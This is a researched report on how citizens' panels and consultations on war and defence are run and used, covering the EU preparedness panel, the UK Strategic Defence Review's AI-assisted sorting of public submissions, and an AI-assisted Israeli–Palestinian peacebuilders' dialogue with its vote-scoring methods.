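Some ideas were grouped outside the panel. The Commission also ran an online debate, and the civic-technology company Make.org analysed the contributions and presented the results to the panel on 24 April and 22 May. *Mini- and maxi‑public link at the European Citizens’ Panel on Preparedness* (2026), the company's account, lists ten dimensions and seventeen topics but does not specify whether a person or a model did the sorting. The debate drew 357 contributions and 69 comments, according to UCP Knowledge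 Network's *Citizens’ Engagement Platform* (2026). One person could read that many in a few days, so AI was hardly necessary. An outsider could also check the sorting by hand, which would be impractical with thousands of submissions.

### What the Commission has done since

Members handed their recommendations to the head of the Commission's civil protection department on 24 May. The Commission set aside June to December 2026 for follow-up. On 3 November it published guidelines for national governments on helping people prepare for emergencies, and said it wanted a yearly EU Preparedness Day from October 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU proposes annual preparedness day to ready citizens for future crises* (2026)). The non-binding guidelines cover 72-hour self-sufficiency, preparedness lessons for young children, access for disabled people and better risk communication.

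All four subjects also appear in the panel's recommendations, and the panel had asked for a Preparedness *Week*. Much of this was already under way, however, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the panel had influence. In March, before the panel first met, the Commission said it was working on 72-hour guidance and on preparedness in early and primary education. Its strategy of March 2025 had already promised a preparedness day. The panel may have affected the details, such as how to reach disabled people, and its own report is due by the end of the year. For now, influence would show most clearly in recommendations the Commission had not already planned, and the local citizens' panels are a good candidate.

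### The assemblies in Kyiv and Germany

In April and May 2026, 45 residents of Kyiv's Obolon district spent three weekends on the question "How can we support veterans and their families?" The district administration organised the assembly with help from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. According to the Council of Europe's *24 recommendations to support veterans and their families* (2026), the members made 24 recommendations to the city and district, and local authorities had committed beforehand to seriously considering the proposals. This promise was modest, but the question was one a district could act on.

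The German assembly of 2021 considered what role Germany should play in the world. About 150 people met online in January and February, during the pandemic. Mehr Demokratie organised the assembly, the parliamentary groups in the Bundestag agreed on the topic, and the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, was its patron. Participants worked on five areas, including peace and security, and wanted Germany to act as a fair partner and mediator.

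The assembly gave Schäuble its report in March 2021. The Bundestag had no duty to act on it, and it is hard to tell whether a policy follows a principle as broad as "mediator". The assembly did more to promote the use of citizens' assemblies than to shape foreign policy. The Bundestag commissioned its own assembly in 2023, on food. Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a €100 billion fund for the armed forces three days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

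| | Preparedness panel | Obolon assembly | German assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How to prepare citizens for crises and carry out the EU's strategy | How to support veterans and their families | What role Germany should play in the world |
| Size | 150 | 45 | About 150 |
| Follow-up | Non-binding guidelines and a planned preparedness day, mostly under way beforehand | A promise of serious consideration | A report to the Bundestag, with no duty to act |

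### What governments keep for themselves

None of the three bodies was asked whether its country should fight, and neither was the citizens' panel that contributed to Britain's 2025 defence review. A lack of authority can explain this in two cases, since the Commission has no army and a Kyiv district cannot decide on mobilisation or a ceasefire. But Germany's Bundestag must approve armed deployments abroad, and it extended the German mission in Afghanistan in the same month that Schäuble received the report. It could have asked 150 citizens about that mission but asked them about Germany's role in the world instead.

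The Conference on the Future of Europe, an EU consultation held in 2021 and 2022, came closest to being an exception. Its final report, hosted by the European Parliament, includes the recommendations of four European citizens' panels in an annex. The panel on the EU's place in the world recommended that any future joint European armed forces serve mainly for self-defence, never for aggression, and deploy outside Europe only in exceptional circumstances and with a UN Security Council mandate.

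Citizens were therefore willing to say when force is acceptable, and they chose much the same condition as the participants in Philadelphia had. But they were writing rules for an army that did not exist. They finished in February 2022, less than two weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, and the Security Council condition would have let Russia veto a deployment there. A panel that met a month later might have noticed this problem. Someone needs to test such rules against difficult cases, and the briefing is the natural place to do it.

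A member of Kosovo's 2024 citizens' assembly told DemocracyNext that with tools like this in the 1990s, "we might have avoided the Yugoslav wars." That may be true, but it would have required the leaders who wanted those wars to convene assemblies and listen to them.

### Whether assemblies change policy

*Europe's Tide of Citizen Assemblies* (Youngs, 2026), a review for the think tank Carnegie Europe, reports that nearly all major European cities now have some form of deliberative process. Authorities increasingly take up what assemblies produce and "no longer treat them as mere PR exercises". Yet democracy scores have stagnated or fallen in many places as assemblies multiplied, and the far right is gaining support in most of the countries that have held many of them.

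Democracy scores are weak evidence of whether assemblies affect policy. An assembly could lead a country to rewrite its law on veterans' pensions without changing its score, and nobody knows what the scores would have been without assemblies. A better test is to track specific recommendations and check whether the authority did something it would not otherwise have done.

The Commission's record on that test is mixed. It annexed the results of its 2025 panel on the EU budget to its legislative proposal, according to *23 recommendations on the EU budget*. Two of those recommendations concerned EU diplomacy, but annexing them did not commit anyone to follow them. The panel on fairness between generations comes closer to passing, because the Commission developed a strategy based on its recommendations (*Treating all generations fairly* (2026)). Elected politicians have paid less attention. One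 official told DemocracyNext that no member of the European Parliament had ever observed a panel.

Weak follow-up can do harm. In *Ensuring citizens' assemblies land*, the political scientist Graham Smith says that failing to make assemblies effective can seriously damage democracy. A couple of members of the 2025 panel complained that there was no point in making recommendations that nobody had to follow.

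### Should everyone else defer to 150 people?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that making the recommendations of mini-publics, such as citizens' panels, binding would require everyone else to defer blindly to a few people. Defenders of mini-publics say governments have good reason to follow the recommendations because they show what the public would think if it were well informed.

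Her argument starts from what makes a mini-public attractive. Its members resemble the population when they arrive, and then they learn things and change their minds. The more they change, the less they resemble the people who stayed at home, who cannot tell whether they would have changed too. In the Iraq poll, participants were less willing than the control group to invade without the Security Council's agreement. Supporters of invasion could not tell from that result which side they would have taken after a weekend in Philadelphia. If the government had followed the majority there, it would have overruled these supporters without giving them a reason, and they could not have voted the participants out.

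One reply is that citizens often defer to small groups. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who would give randomly chosen assemblies real legislative power, points out that elected parliaments also decide on behalf of everyone else, and that a lottery at least gives each person an equal chance of a seat. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren argue that deference need not be blind, because people who lack time to study a question can reasonably trust a mini-public to guide them, as they might trust a well-informed friend with no stake in the matter. These replies have some merit, but voters can remove a parliament and not a citizens' panel, and a panel would struggle to earn the trust that MacKenzie and Warren describe if its commissioner also wrote the strategy under discussion.

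A more practical reply is that nearly all these bodies only advise. Lafont does not object to a mini-public that gives other people reasons and leaves the decision to them. Ireland did something close to this on abortion. An assembly recommended changing the law, but the change needed voters' approval, which two-thirds gave in a 2018 referendum.

War strengthens Lafont's objection because deaths can't be undone, whereas a bad recommendation about warning sirens can be reversed the following year. The burdens of war also fall very unevenly. Conscripts have a stronger claim than most people to be given reasons, and telling them that 150 citizens thought about it carefully doesn't provide one. Secrecy can also block the remedy that Lafont allows, because panel members persuaded by classified evidence could not share their reasons, and the public would again have to take their word. A government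 that wanted a war could then present the panel's approval as the people's consent.

Still, without a panel, the public usually defers to even fewer people. Before the strikes on Iran, the secretary of state briefed eight members of Congress. Lafont's objection seems decisive against letting a mini-public authorise a war, or letting a government cite one as its authority. It is much weaker against a panel that can only ask for more evidence or more time. A panel on Iran could have published a list of questions for the president to answer before Congress voted, without requiring anyone to defer to it.

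## The British defence review that used AI to read public submissions

In 2024 the British government sought views on defence mainly through written submissions. About 1,700 individuals and organisations sent more than 8,000 responses, and the Ministry of Defence used AI to help analyse them. This was the first use of AI in developing a British defence strategy, according to DSEI's *SME plays major role in delivering UK's Strategic Defence Review* (2025), an article from the organisers of a defence trade fair. The ministry refused to name the tool while the review was under way, and contributors still cannot find out how their responses were processed.

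### What the review asked

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, commissioned the Strategic Defence Review in July 2024. Three people from outside the government led it: Lord Robertson, a former defence secretary and head of NATO; General Sir Richard Barrons, a retired senior commander; and Fiona Hill, a foreign-policy expert. Their report, *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (UK Government, 2025), made 62 recommendations, and the government accepted them all.

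From 28 August to 30 September 2024, contributors could respond online to 23 propositions about British defence. Army Technology (2024) reported that the responses totalled more than 2.2 million words and came from members of the public, companies, academics, politicians, allies, and serving and retired military personnel.

The UK government had ruled out some answers in advance. Its *Strategic Defence Review 2024-2025 terms of reference* declared a "total commitment" to nuclear weapons and kept NATO as the cornerstone of defence. A contributor could argue for giving up nuclear weapons, but the reviewers could only consider how efficiently and effectively the nuclear programme was run.

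### How much people read

Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, told Parliament on 15 October that AI was helping the team to "comprehend and analyse" the responses. He said it did not replace human judgment and that the three reviewers alone would decide on the drafting. An MP then asked whether a person would first read every submission in full. Pollard (2024) replied in *Strategic Defence Review*, one of several written answers under that title, that AI was "just one part of the process" and helped the team concentrate on detailed reading and discussion, but he did not confirm that a person would read every submission in full.

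Robertson gave more detail at a Defence Committee hearing in December 2024, recorded in *Oral evidence* (2024). He said the team had used "a couple of these tools" to sort submissions that would have taken the reviewers years to read. The reviewers had read everything from inside the MOD and "quite a substantial number" of the other submissions. It is unclear whether anyone on their staff read the rest.

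"Years" seems far too high. The average response was about 275 words, and someone reading 250 words a minute could read all 2.2 million words in about 150 hours, or four working weeks. Robertson had a secretariat of about 20 people, who could have divided the reading and finished in a day. Careful analysis is slower, but even at a tenth of that speed they would have needed about two weeks. The review also received papers from more than 200 companies and over 100 think tanks and academic bodies, which may have added a lot of reading. AI probably saved useful time, but the ministry could also have had a person read every response.

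The reviewers' reading also favoured insiders. They saw the department's arguments in full, while an outsider's argument might reach them only if the software or an official selected it. The department had other advantages too. During October and November, panels with more than 150 outside experts tested the MOD's answers to the propositions, and Barrons later told MPs that the review's ideas belonged to the MOD and the armed forces as much as to the reviewers. If the public's responses had little influence, errors in sorting them would have done little damage to the final report, though that would hardly reassure the people who wrote them.

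### What the ministry disclosed

Before any minister had named a supplier, The Spectator's *Should the MoD be using AI for our defence strategy?* (12 October 2024) reported that the government had agreed a contract over the summer with Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Palantir was to design a program that would look for key words and themes in the submissions and summarise them for the review's secretariat.

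Pollard confirmed the use of AI three days later, but the MOD would not tell Army Technology which program was used. On 16 October an MP asked which company had the contract. Five days later, Pollard cited a procurement rule that exempts some research and development contracts and did not name a company.

Army Technology then made a freedom of information request for the program's name, owner and contract value. The review's secretariat withheld all three, arguing that disclosure "would likely prejudice current and future strategy development and operational capability". It relied on exemptions for defence, commercial interests and information intended for future publication. It did disclose that the AI ran in a segregated cloud with no connection to the ministry's other programs. In December an MP asked whether British programmers had written the software, and Pollard replied only that the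 ministry was working with "several technology providers".

The review came out on 2 June 2025. Its appendix describes the consultation in some detail but does not mention AI. On 3 June, Edward Jackson, co-founder of the small British company Oxford Dynamics, announced on LinkedIn that the company's AVIS ("A Very Intelligent System") had analysed and sorted the responses. Jackson told DSEI that AVIS did the summarising, clustering and searching, while Palantir supplied the "data integration and infrastructure backbone".

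This is compatible with the earlier report about Palantir. AVIS may have run on Palantir's platform, and Robertson mentioned more than one tool. Palantir may also have done some of the analysis itself. In Harwell Campus' *AI Start-Up Oxford Dynamics Supports Government with Strategic Defence Review*, Oxford Dynamics' other founder, Shefali Sharma, says that AVIS "augments Palantir's technology", which doesn't make clear how the work was divided.

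Neither the ministry nor the companies have said what instructions the software received, what the work cost, or whether other providers took part. Jackson described the system as "air-gapped", which normally means physically disconnected from other networks. But the secretariat gave the example of a virtual private cloud, which usually uses software to separate users of shared machines, so one of these descriptions may be imprecise.

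There was a reasonable case for some secrecy during the review. Serving personnel and allied governments had sent in their views, and an attacker who knew which software was used could have looked for weaknesses in it. The Spectator also reported suspicions that some contributors had filled their submissions with phrases they expected the AI to pick out, and naming the tool might have helped them. But the call for evidence closed on 30 September, before any of these questions were asked, so nobody could have rewritten a submission in response. The supplier could also publish the tool's name on LinkedIn as soon as the review was out, which is odd if the name was sensitive.

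### What a contributor could not find out or challenge

By December 2024 the reviewers had split some of the propositions, and Robertson told MPs there were now about 35. Barrons gave the example of space, which had originally been part of the proposition on air. If a retired air force officer had answered that proposition with two paragraphs on protecting satellites, a person or software should have passed those paragraphs to the experts on space.

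The officer had no way of checking that this happened, because the ministry did not publish the headings under which the software grouped responses. The space panel might have seen the full text, a phrase in a summary or nothing. The ministry also announced no way to correct a mistake. In June 2025 an MP asked whether it had published or summarised the findings from the call for evidence. Pollard (2025), in *Strategic Defence Review*, replied that the findings had informed the expert panels, whose output was in the review.

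Secret evidence makes it even harder to tell what happened to an argument. In the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), taken nine days after the review was published, Robertson said the reviewers had access to any information they needed, however highly classified, and that some aspects of defence would have to stay secret. If the review ignored the officer's advice on satellites, classified evidence might have outweighed it, or the software might have dropped it.

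Jackson says AVIS produced "fully traceable outputs", so that staff could check each of its conclusions against the source material. This is valuable because it lets staff catch claims that no contributor made. But the check would miss any submission that AVIS left out, and omission is a recognised risk with AI summaries. To find omissions, staff would have had to start from the submissions and look for each one in the output.

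They could have done this with a sample. If the AI had mishandled 5% of the 8,000 responses, officials checking 400 at random would have expected to find about 20 errors. The Spectator argued that a handful of officials could not properly oversee such a large task, and that if they could, there would be no reason to automate it. But a handful of officials could check a sample without having to read every response. They may have done something similar, since Pollard said that "rigorous controls" applied to the data, but none of the ministers' answers gives an error rate.

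The ministry could also have told each contributor where it had filed their response, and published the number of responses under each heading. Defence often gets exemptions from transparency rules, but these steps probably wouldn't have revealed any military secrets.

### The suppliers' interest in the result

Both companies named in connection with the review sell to defence ministries. DSEI calls Palantir a prime contractor. Oxford Dynamics had received defence innovation grants and, according to Harwell Campus, a £1 million MOD contract to develop a robot for chemical and biological incidents.

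The review called greater use of autonomy and AI an "immediate priority" for the armed forces. It recommended a protected fund for defence AI and spending at least 10% of the MOD's equipment budget on novel technologies each year. Companies like these could gain a lot from that, and the founders of Oxford Dynamics publicly welcomed the review's commitment to innovation. There is no evidence that either company biased the analysis, and the war in Ukraine gave the reviewers an obvious independent reason to recommend more drones and AI. Still, a contributor who thought the forces were buying too much unproven software would have had good reason to ask who was sorting the responses, which the ministry would not disclose.

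MPs did ask about conflicts of interest among the people involved. Robertson replied that he and Barrons had stood back from anything that might compromise them, and that the panel members had all declared their interests. The question mattered particularly for Barrons, because ADS's *UDSS Members contribute to SDR* (2025) describes him as co-founder and co-chair of Universal Defence and Security Solutions, whose members contributed to the review. Robertson did not mention any declarations from the AI suppliers, and the published review names the panellists without listing their interests.

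### The Citizens' Panel

The reviewers also wanted to hear from people who would never answer a call for evidence. In late 2024 they and the MOD set up a Citizens' Panel to learn what the public thought could be "reasonably expected" of defence. According to the review's appendix, the members came from "a cross-section of society". Hill described them to MPs as "a rather random selection". The appendix doesn't give the panel's size or specify whether its members were chosen by lot, so it is unclear whether the panel was a mini-public.

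The ministry took the members to four of its sites, including bases of the individual services and the headquarters of its digital branch at Corsham. At each one, defence staff briefed them, answered questions and showed them new equipment. The appendix mentions no outside critics and no sessions in which members weighed competing options. The organisers of the 2003 Philadelphia poll had at least let participants hear from a peace campaigner and a libertarian.

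The panel produced "a range of perspectives" rather than recommendations, and the review prints these as short quotations beside its own text. In a chapter arguing that Britain has spent too little, a member who visited Rollestone Camp says "We do need to put more into our defences". Others call for investment in people who understand technology and in "brains, minds, and innovation". In the quotation from Corsham, a member wants the MOD to explain "why we should be giving our tax money" to it, which the review uses to support its case for educating the public about defence. The members may well have held these views, but readers can't tell how common the views were or what the members said that the reviewers chose not to print.

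Hill told MPs in June 2025 that the panel had been very informative in the later stages of writing, and that the reviewers could perhaps have started it earlier. Barrons told the same hearing that the first draft was finished on 20 December 2024, so a panel set up late that year had little chance to influence it. Hill said earlier feedback might have helped to shape the report's launch, but she didn't suggest it would have changed the recommendations.

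### The national conversation so far

The review recommended staying in contact with the public through a government-led "national conversation". It proposed two years of public events across the country to explain the threats Britain faces, the part society must play and the case for spending more on defence.

Little of this has happened. In December 2025 a defence minister, Carns (2025), told Parliament that the work had begun with efforts to familiarise the public with its role, and pointed to an existing government website on preparing for emergencies. That same month, the head of the armed forces urged everyone to contribute to the conversation (UK Government, *Chief of the Defence Staff speech 15 December 2025*, 2025). But the House of Commons Defence Committee had found that the conversation was "yet to start", as quoted in RUSI's *The UK Whole of Society Defence and the Reality of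 Modern War*.

In March 2026 an MP asked the MOD and the Cabinet Office how many public events and private meetings their ministers had held for the conversation. Pollard (2026) answered for the MOD, and Jarvis (2026), in *Defence and Security*, answered for the Cabinet Office. Their answers began in almost identical words, saying that ministers have regular discussions with officials and experts. According to Ingham, by late May Hill was telling a committee that the conversation was something "we have yet to see".

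The government renewed the promise that summer in its military spending plan, which called it a "national conversation campaign". In September a minister said a resilience campaign due later in the year would give households more information about threats from hostile states, as well as advice on emergencies (UK Defence Journal (2026)).

That campaign, Be Ready, began on 22 October 2026 and will run for three years. It advises households to prepare for three days of disruption, much as the European Commission does. The Cabinet Office's launch announcement, *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026), mentions storms and wildfires but not war or hostile states. The campaign's website also mentions cyber attacks. Charities helped to design the advice, but the announcement doesn't ask for the public's views on defence. PoliticsHome's *Government Criticised Over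 'Lacklustre' National Resilience Campaign Launch* (2026) reported criticism within a day. Driscoll (2026), in *Action stations*, was more sympathetic and pointed out that British people expect a lot from the state but don't much like it telling them what to do.

### Hearing the public or winning it over

Most of the evidence suggests that the government designed the conversation to win support. The review recommends explaining things to the public, including why they should pay more. Hill told MPs that the whole process of engagement, including after the launch, was meant to get people "basically supportive of the implementation". BISA's conference session *Public discourse, public opinion and national security* (2026) noted that both the defence review and the National Security Strategy treat an "engaged and supportive" public as crucial. Ministers have since described the conversation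 mostly in terms of awareness and preparedness.

This is defensible, because an elected government may argue openly for its policy, and doing so with reasons is persuasion rather than manipulation. People also can't debate threats they haven't been told about. Chatham House's *Will the UK's next prime minister finally have a 'national conversation'* (2026) argues that withholding information about threats can damage public confidence, and that explaining them would help the government win approval for higher spending, which will probably require tax rises, borrowing or cuts elsewhere.

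Chatham House also says that including the public in decisions can build long-term trust, but the government's plans for this are thin. Rethinking Security (2026) goes further and wants the public to routinely debate threats, possible responses and trade-offs, with access to "a broad spectrum of opinion". Some participants would conclude that Britain should spend less on its armed forces, or spend the money on diplomacy instead. The review's recommendation doesn't specify who would record their conclusions, who in government would have to read them, or which decision they could still affect.

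The reviewers wanted to hear from outsiders and consulted far more widely than they had to. But the conversation they proposed is closer to a public information campaign, and the government would do better to call it one. If ministers present it as listening and use AI to summarise what people say at the events, they could cite the summary as evidence of public support. The people who attended would be no more able to check that summary than the contributors of 2024 were.

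## AI-assisted dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

In 2024, a group of Israelis and Palestinians who work for peace organisations used AI to sort and condense what they had written, then voted on the statements it drafted. Their method built on consultations that the United Nations had been running since 2020. Britain's defence review also used AI to sort and condense contributions, but the contributors never saw the results.

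### The UN's online dialogues

Remesh, an American company, makes software for large group discussions. A moderator sends everyone the same question, people answer anonymously in their own words, and each person then votes on a sample of the other answers. *Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) counts more than 60 UN dialogues of this kind, in places such as Yemen, Libya, Iraq, Lebanon and Haiti. The Finnish peacemaking organisation CMI (2026) says up to 1,000 people can take part at a time.

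The first large consultation of this kind took place in Yemen in June 2020. Over two days, more than 500 Yemenis discussed the prospects for a nationwide ceasefire, the future of the political process, and measures to relieve the humanitarian crisis (OSESGY, *UN Special Envoy’s office for Yemen concludes first online mass consultations*, 2020). *Concerns and hopes of Yemenis at heart of UN plans*, carried by InsuranceNewsNet, puts the number at over 650, mostly from civil society, and reports that the overwhelming majority wanted an immediate ceasefire. Martin Griffiths, then the UN envoy, said his office would use such consultations to inform its proposals and mediation strategy, and acknowledged their limits "in terms of reach and representation" (OSESGY). *AI Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* (Kufus, 2026) describes a similar, newer exercise with young people.

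In Libya the UN used the answers more forcefully. Stephanie Williams, then head of the UN mission there, held dialogues during the ceasefire negotiations, and a Libyan news channel broadcast them live. EnterpriseAM reported that the UN then brought the responses to the talks and presented them as mass public opinion. In ICIP's *Peace in the Digital Age* (2025), Williams describes how AI summaries of people's positions helped put pressure on Libya's political class.

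This is a benefit because negotiators can less easily claim to speak for people who have just given their own views. But an online dialogue reaches only people who have internet access and choose to join, so calling them "the public" was an overstatement. The mediator who gained leverage from the summary had also commissioned it, and the politicians in the negotiations had no obvious way to check it.

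### Three groups, first apart and then together

The Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of more than 160 organisations, ran the Israeli–Palestinian dialogue with Remesh from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. It invited participants through its member organisations. The organisers divided them into Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. They made the last group separate because a division into only Israelis and Palestinians might have marginalised it.

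Each group first held its own dialogue. Israeli Jews went first, without any reassuring results from the others to look at, because the organisers thought the stronger side should take that risk. Konya and colleagues estimate that at least 70, 28 and 13 people took a meaningful part in the three separate dialogues, and 138 in the joint one that followed. (An earlier version by Konya and colleagues gives about 120 for the joint dialogue.)

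The separate dialogues asked about values, hopes and "red lines", which were things participants would not do or would not accept from the other side. Some answers matched well. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. Other matches were loose. Palestinians also objected to supporting the war and calling the Israeli army moral, but the nearest Israeli red line was harming Palestinian civilians, which someone can oppose while still supporting the army.

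One Israeli red line was "the justification for the attack on October 7". When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders met to review the results, some worried that this would prevent anyone from discussing why the attack had happened. The group agreed that participants could not justify the attack, meaning claim that it was morally right, but could explain it, meaning analyse what caused it. This distinction may have been the project's most useful idea for a debate about war, and the group reached it by talking to one another, without AI.

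### From answers to statements

Representatives of each side reviewed every question and message before participants saw it. In the joint dialogue, people wrote in Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic or English, and Google Translate immediately translated each answer into the other two languages. The organisers told participants about the translation and asked them to write simply.

No participant had time to vote on every answer, so the software predicted the missing votes from patterns in the votes people did cast. If most people who liked two answers also liked a third, the software will probably predict that another person who liked the first two would like the third. The predictions are least accurate for people with unusual combinations of views, and probably for the smallest groups, which supply few votes to learn from.

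The organisers then looked for answers with support in every group. They used two methods and kept whatever either one found. The first was max-min agreement, which ranks statements by the level of support in the group that supports them least. The second was the algorithm behind Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that adds context to posts when people who usually disagree both find a note helpful. It models each person's vote on a statement like this:

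vote ≈ μ + iₚ + iₛ + fₚ · fₛ

Here μ is the general tendency to agree, iₚ is how readily person p agrees with statements in general, and iₛ is the statement's appeal after accounting for which side people are on. The last term multiplies the person's position on the main line of disagreement by the statement's slant along it. The organisers kept statements with high appeal and little slant. They wanted this second method because they also measured support by age, gender and religiosity, and a wrong prediction for one small subgroup could have eliminated an answer that bridged the main divide.

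Models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series drafted the statements in two steps, first listing the distinct ideas in the selected answers and then writing a short statement for each, in the participants' own words where possible. Models can describe the same war differently in different languages, so the organisers tested the drafting beforehand in Hebrew and Arabic. Native speakers compared sets of statements without knowing how the model had produced them, and always preferred those produced with instructions in their own language.

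Local language experts checked the drafts against the original answers, and a group with members from all sides had to judge the list fair before it went to a vote. Konya and colleagues say the drafting took a few hours, whereas negotiation among many parties can take months. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, also redrafts statements after participants criticise them. Konya and colleagues suggest this approach for future work.

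In the final vote, participants rated every statement on a five-point scale and ranked the statements in order of agreement. This stage used no predicted votes and no AI in the counting, so anyone with the ballots could have repeated the calculation. Representatives of each side also reviewed the results.

### How max-min agreement works

Let a(s, G) be the share of group G that agrees with statement s. With three groups, the score is the smallest of the three shares:

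aₘᵢₙ(s) = min{a(s, G₁), a(s, G₂), a(s, G₃)}

Suppose 130 people in three groups vote on two statements.

| | Group 1 (100 people) | Group 2 (20) | Group 3 (10) | All 130 people | Average of the groups | Max-min score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 95% | 40% | 90% | 86% | 75% | 40% |
| Statement B | 72% | 75% | 70% | 72% | 72% | 70% |

Statement A has more support among all 130 people, and it still leads if each group counts equally. It loses on max-min agreement because 12 of the 20 people in group 2 reject it. That result seems right if the aim is a joint position, since most of group 2 would be embarrassed to see statement A published in its name.

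The method gives members of small groups a lot of power, though. If four people in group 3 rejected a statement, its score could not exceed 60%, and it would rank below statement B even if the other 126 people all supported it. Small groups also make the score unstable, because one person in group 3 can change it by ten percentage points.

How organisers define the groups also affects the scores. Splitting a group in two can lower a statement's score but never raise it, because the whole group's figure averages its parts. If the organisers had also separated Gaza from the West Bank, some statements might have scored lower. The published counts combine the two, so readers cannot tell how many participants lived in Gaza.

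### Equal-power scoring

Max-min agreement shows which statements every group accepts, but not which ones matter most to them. The rankings were meant to show which mattered most, but a simple count of them would have given Israeli Jews 70% of the weight. Of the 71 people who voted on all ten published statements, 50 were Israeli Jews, 14 were Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and 7 were Palestinian citizens of Israel.

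The organisers instead scored the rankings within each group and averaged the three results, using two methods. Under the Dowdall method, a statement earns 1 point from each person who ranks it first, half a point from each who ranks it second, a third of a point from each who ranks it third, and so on. The group's score is the average over its members, and the final score is the average over the groups. Under the instant runoff method, the organisers calculated the share of each group that ranked each statement first, averaged those shares over the groups, and removed the statement with the lowest average in each round.

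Each group therefore had a third of the influence on the ranking, and one Palestinian citizen of Israel counted for about as much as seven Israeli Jews. The two Palestinian groups together had two-thirds of the influence. If the organisers had recognised only two sides, Palestinians would have had half. There are decent political arguments for either arrangement. Equal-power scoring makes influence equal only among the groups the organisers have chosen.

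### The results, and how few people voted

| Statement | Lowest agreement in any group |
|---|---|
| *To world leaders* | |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 93% |
| International fund to lay the foundations of a comprehensive solution | 93% |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% |
| Global coalition for Gaza's reconstruction | 90% |
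| *To people in the region* | |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 92% |
| Pressure governments to end hostilities and negotiate peace | 84% |
| Recognise both peoples' right of self-determination | 96% |
| Regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% |

The ceasefire and hostage release ranked first among the demands to world leaders, with a Dowdall score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.33 for the next highest.

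These percentages are less precise than they look. Among seven or eight voters, one person who did not agree would have pulled the group's figure below 90%, so every Palestinian citizen of Israel who voted must have agreed with nine of the ten statements. That unanimity is striking, but the group was very small. Only about half as many people voted on all ten statements as took part in the joint dialogue. Some of the others may have been busy, and some may have stayed away because they disliked the statements, which would have inflated the agreement.

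Konya and colleagues chose not to publish figures for each side, in case someone used them to sow division. But the groups were so small that readers can work some of them out anyway. The lowest figure in the table, 84%, must come from the Israeli Jews, because no number of votes out of 7, 8 or 14 rounds to it. The published version gives this figure to the statement about pressing governments to negotiate, while the earlier version gave it to the one about ending the occupation, so the published table is presumably a correction. Organisers who want to protect a group's figures should check whether readers could work them out from the group sizes before releasing any scores.

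### What the dialogue leaves uncertain

All the participants already worked for peace. Konya and colleagues observe that citizens' assemblies usually produce recommendations with 60% to 95% support, but assembly members include people who disagree about the basic aim. The Israeli participants' views differ greatly from those of the Israeli public. In July 2026, 29% of Israel's Jewish public supported negotiations with the Palestinian Authority, according to Tel Aviv University's *Peace Index* (2026).

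There was no control group either. Nobody asked the participants to vote on statements drafted by human mediators, or to vote on a list of statements before the dialogue began. We therefore don't know whether the process created agreement or found existing agreement, or whether AI did this better than people would have. The strongest case for the AI is that it saved time, which made it practical to hold four dialogues in a few months. Konya works for Remesh and a co-author works for ALLMEP, so the organisers were also largely evaluating their own work.

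The published results are selective. The joint dialogue covered more topics than the two in the table, and readers can't tell how many ended in disagreement. ALLMEP's *AI PULSE Phase I summary* (2024) describes the differences in more detail. Jewish Israelis emphasised relationships and trauma, while Palestinians emphasised justice, self-determination and ending the occupation. Participants also split over strategy, with 53% preferring to pressure leaders and 42% preferring to build public support first.

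A method that rewards agreement will tend to select vague statements, as Konya and colleagues acknowledge. Support for human dignity, for example, is something hardly anyone in a peace organisation would vote against. At least among these people, the method can also produce contentious demands, such as ending the occupation. But even the top-ranked demand, for a ceasefire and the release of all hostages, doesn't specify the order of events, so two people could both vote for it while disagreeing completely about which should come first. Negotiators can't avoid such questions. Tel Aviv University's pollsters, for example, describe a 2026 proposal under which a Palestinian administration and an international force would arrive in Gaza before anyone disarmed Hamas.

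No person checked the live translations, so some participants probably voted on answers that did not mean what their writers intended. A bad translation or prediction could also have removed a good answer before anyone drafted the statements. The final vote let participants reject distorted statements but not restore missing ones. The British review had the same weakness, although participants in this dialogue at least saw the finished list.

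How much participants deliberated is also debatable. They read and voted on one another's answers but did not reply to one another, and they had no briefing materials or experts to question. The facilitators who argued over "justification" were fully deliberating, but what most participants did was closer to answering an unusually open survey. One participant complained that "Everything is so fast. It's hard to think", and another wanted to speak to the others and see their faces. Others valued the anonymity because it let them write without fear of being judged. Palestinians who face risks at home for working with Israelis might not have taken part without it.

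The organisers had an interest in the outcome too. They chose the two published topics based on what ALLMEP and its members could use in their advocacy, and they told NGOs in the invitation that the results would help them with messaging and donors. One of the five demands was to give organisations like theirs a place in peace talks. The organisers did not hide any of this, so it is hard to call it manipulation. But ALLMEP was collecting material for a campaign as well as listening, as the British government was with its national conversation.

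### Follow-up in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 ALLMEP held a larger dialogue and a follow-up poll with about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders (ALLMEP's *AI Pulse*). Eight working groups at a conference in Paris received the results, along with more than 80 reports and studies (ALLMEP's *Amidst Regional Escalation, Civil Society Took Center Stage in Paris*). A French diplomat later called the conference's text "the backbone" of the New York Declaration, a diplomatic statement on the two-state solution that 151 countries endorsed. This suggests the peacebuilders had some influence, though nobody can separate the effect of the AI-assisted dialogue from that of the reports and the people at the conference. In June 2026 a second Paris conference sent the G7 leaders recommendations from 150 civil society leaders (PR Newswire's *G7 Leaders Confront Middle East Crisis with Joint Israeli-Palestinian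 Proposals in Hand* (2026)).

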